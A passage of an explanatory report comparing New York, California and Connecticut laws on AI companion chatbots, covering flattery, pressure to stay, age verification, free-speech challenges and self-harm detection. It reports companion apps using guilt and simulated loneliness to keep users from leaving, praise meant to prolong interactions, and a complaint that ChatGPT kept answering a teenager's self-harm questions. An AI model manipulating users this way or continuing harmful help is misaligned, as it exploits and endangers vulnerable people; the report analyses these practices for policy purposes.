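| Praise | No flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context | No excessive praise intended to prolong the interaction |
| Memory of personal matters | Not from earlier sessions or after 12 hours | Off by default, with more leeway from age 16 | No rule |
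| Pressure to stay | No emotional appeals | No discouraging breaks | No simulated loneliness, guilt or abandonment |
| Asking for money to keep the relationship | No specific rule | Covered | Covered |
| Penalty | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional | Penalties under the state's unfair trade practices law |

Connecticut's rule on pressure to stay describes almost exactly the behavior De Freitas and colleagues found when they said goodbye to companion apps. But it only protects users under eighteen, so Dana may still tell an adult user that she will be lonely without him. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques for users of any age, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and spending ten extra minutes in an app is unlikely to qualify.

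Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, asked California to protect all users, not just children, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Some of the rules would suit adults. A man who chose a companion wants a simulated relationship, so banning simulated relationships would take away what he came for. He would lose very little if his companion, Dana, couldn't make him feel guilty for leaving or ask for money to keep the relationship going.

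None of these three laws has taken effect, so nobody knows whether they work. The month-long trial of warm and cold models suggests that people may become less attached if companions stop claiming feelings, though its participants were adults.

### Flattery, free speech and proof of age

New York's rule on flattery became broader as the bill advanced. The original bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051*, covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, though it also banned the chatbot from calling itself "I". The final law drops the ban on "I" and the link to safety, and it doesn't define flattery, so "That's a smart question" could be a violation. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". CCIA (2026),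 a technology trade association that asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill, says the ban on encouraging self-isolation could cover basic public health warnings. For example, a chatbot might hesitate to tell a teenager with flu to stay at home.

New York's attorney general can clarify these terms by regulation and is the only official who can sue, so a lawsuit over a stray compliment is unlikely. The office also helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Developers may still prefer not to depend on its restraint, and narrower wording would be a better solution. California dropped the term "excessively sycophantic" after industry groups called it subjective, and its test is now whether praise is out of proportion to the context. Connecticut's test is whether the praise is meant to prolong the interaction. Neither law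 removes all the vagueness, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that Connecticut doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence".

Opponents also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues that the amendment protects a chatbot's output through the rights of the developer who designs it and the user who prompts it. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Minnesota SF 4997 and Proposed Amendments* (2026) warns that vague rules in a Minnesota bill would make companies censor too much or withdraw useful tools.

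The staff of the California committee reply that a language model generates its words without any person choosing the message. They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 Supreme Court case that technology may weaken the connection between an AI's output and human expression. They also note that a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in the lawsuit over the death of Megan Garcia's son. That case has since settled, so the wider question of whether free-speech protection covers AI output remains open.

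The staff add that SB 1119 mostly targets content that would probably make an adult liable for saying it to a child. This argument is strong when a chatbot encourages suicide or talks about sex, but it is a weak defence of New York's rules on flattery and opinions, because adults can lawfully flatter children and give them opinions. Time limits may also be vulnerable in court, even though they don't restrict particular words. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court has blocked a comparable one-hour limit for minors on social media in Virginia.

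Rules for minors affect adults because the operator has to find out who is a minor. In New York, an operator may offer the twelve features only after determining by a permitted method that the user isn't a minor. The man with the menu would therefore have to prove his age to keep talking to Dana as she is. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) raises this concern, and the statute supports it, since an adult can't simply declare his age. Someone who values a companion for its privacy may not want to provide a passport to keep using it.

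The law limits this burden by requiring operators, until regulations set the details, to offer more than one method, including one that doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must also delete the information immediately unless another law requires them to keep it. California's system may be easier for many users, because phones will send apps the user's age bracket. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that this is harder with browsers, and that draft rules would allow facial age estimates, identity documents or cryptographic proof. A California operator can also avoid age checks by giving everyone the children's protections, though adults might not pay for a companion that can't express affection.

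CCIA would apply New York's law only to children under 13, in line with federal privacy law. But Garcia's son was 14, and Adam Raine, whose death led to a lawsuit over ChatGPT, was 16. Popular AI cites a survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in which 52% used AI companions at least a few times a month. CCIA expects a strict law to push minors towards unregulated foreign services. Some will probably switch, but that is a reason to monitor the effect rather than to exclude all teenagers from the law's protection.

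### Reminders triggered by what someone writes

To send a reminder when the user seems confused, rather than on a timer, the software would have to detect signs that he expects to meet Dana, thinks she has a human life, or believes she is conscious. A single message isn't enough to tell confusion from fiction, so the software would also have to check whether he set up a fiction, whether he has left it, and what he has said about Dana before. When the signs conflict, Dana could step out of character and ask, "Are we still in the story?" That would interrupt less than a formal notice and might reveal more about what he believes.

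Companies already have to build some of the systems needed to protect users. All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Connecticut's law applies to any user whose words clearly indicate a risk, and requires a further referral, consistent with clinical best practice, if such words recur. If a California operator finds a credible and imminent threat to a child, it must notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

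These messages offer help and should be kept separate from any attempt to correct a false belief. If a man writes that he wants to die and Dana replies that she is a machine without feelings, he may take it as a rejection and stop writing before she offers him a phone number. It would be safer for Dana to respond to what he wrote, connect him with a person, and mention that she is an AI only if a false belief is adding to the danger, such as the belief that death would let him join her.

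Detection also doesn't protect people if the chatbot then responds badly. The California committee quotes a complaint in which ChatGPT told Adam Raine it knew what he was asking, yet still answered questions that should have ended the ordinary conversation. No published trial seems to have tested whether content-triggered identity reminders help, or how often they would interrupt someone who was not confused.

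### How the measures compare

| Measure | Unaware user | Aware user | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face checks | Make stolen photographs harder to use, but don't show who is typing | Little use | Weak, with no trial of their effect on losses |
| Personhood credentials | Limit mass accounts, but a verified person can use an AI | Little use | Very weak, mainly a proposal |
| Selfies, video calls and trick questions | Help until operators learn to pass them | Not needed for identity | Weak and quickly outdated |
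| Checks through third parties | Can expose a false story if the user has doubts | Can expose a false request for money | Weak, from individual cases |
| Whole-conversation detection | Can warn of fraud, perhaps late | Can warn of fraud by an admitted AI | Weak for preventing losses |
| Payment warnings and delays | Often stop payments | Can do the same | Moderate, but without control groups |
| Reimbursement | Returns some of the money | Can do the same after fraud | Clear legal benefit, weak evidence of prevention |
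| Conduct laws | Little use against fraudsters | Broad for minors, narrow for adults | Indirect, since these laws have yet to take effect |
| Content-triggered reminders | Could correct a false belief if the operator is honest | Could correct growing confusion, but may hurt someone in distress | Very weak, with no direct trial |
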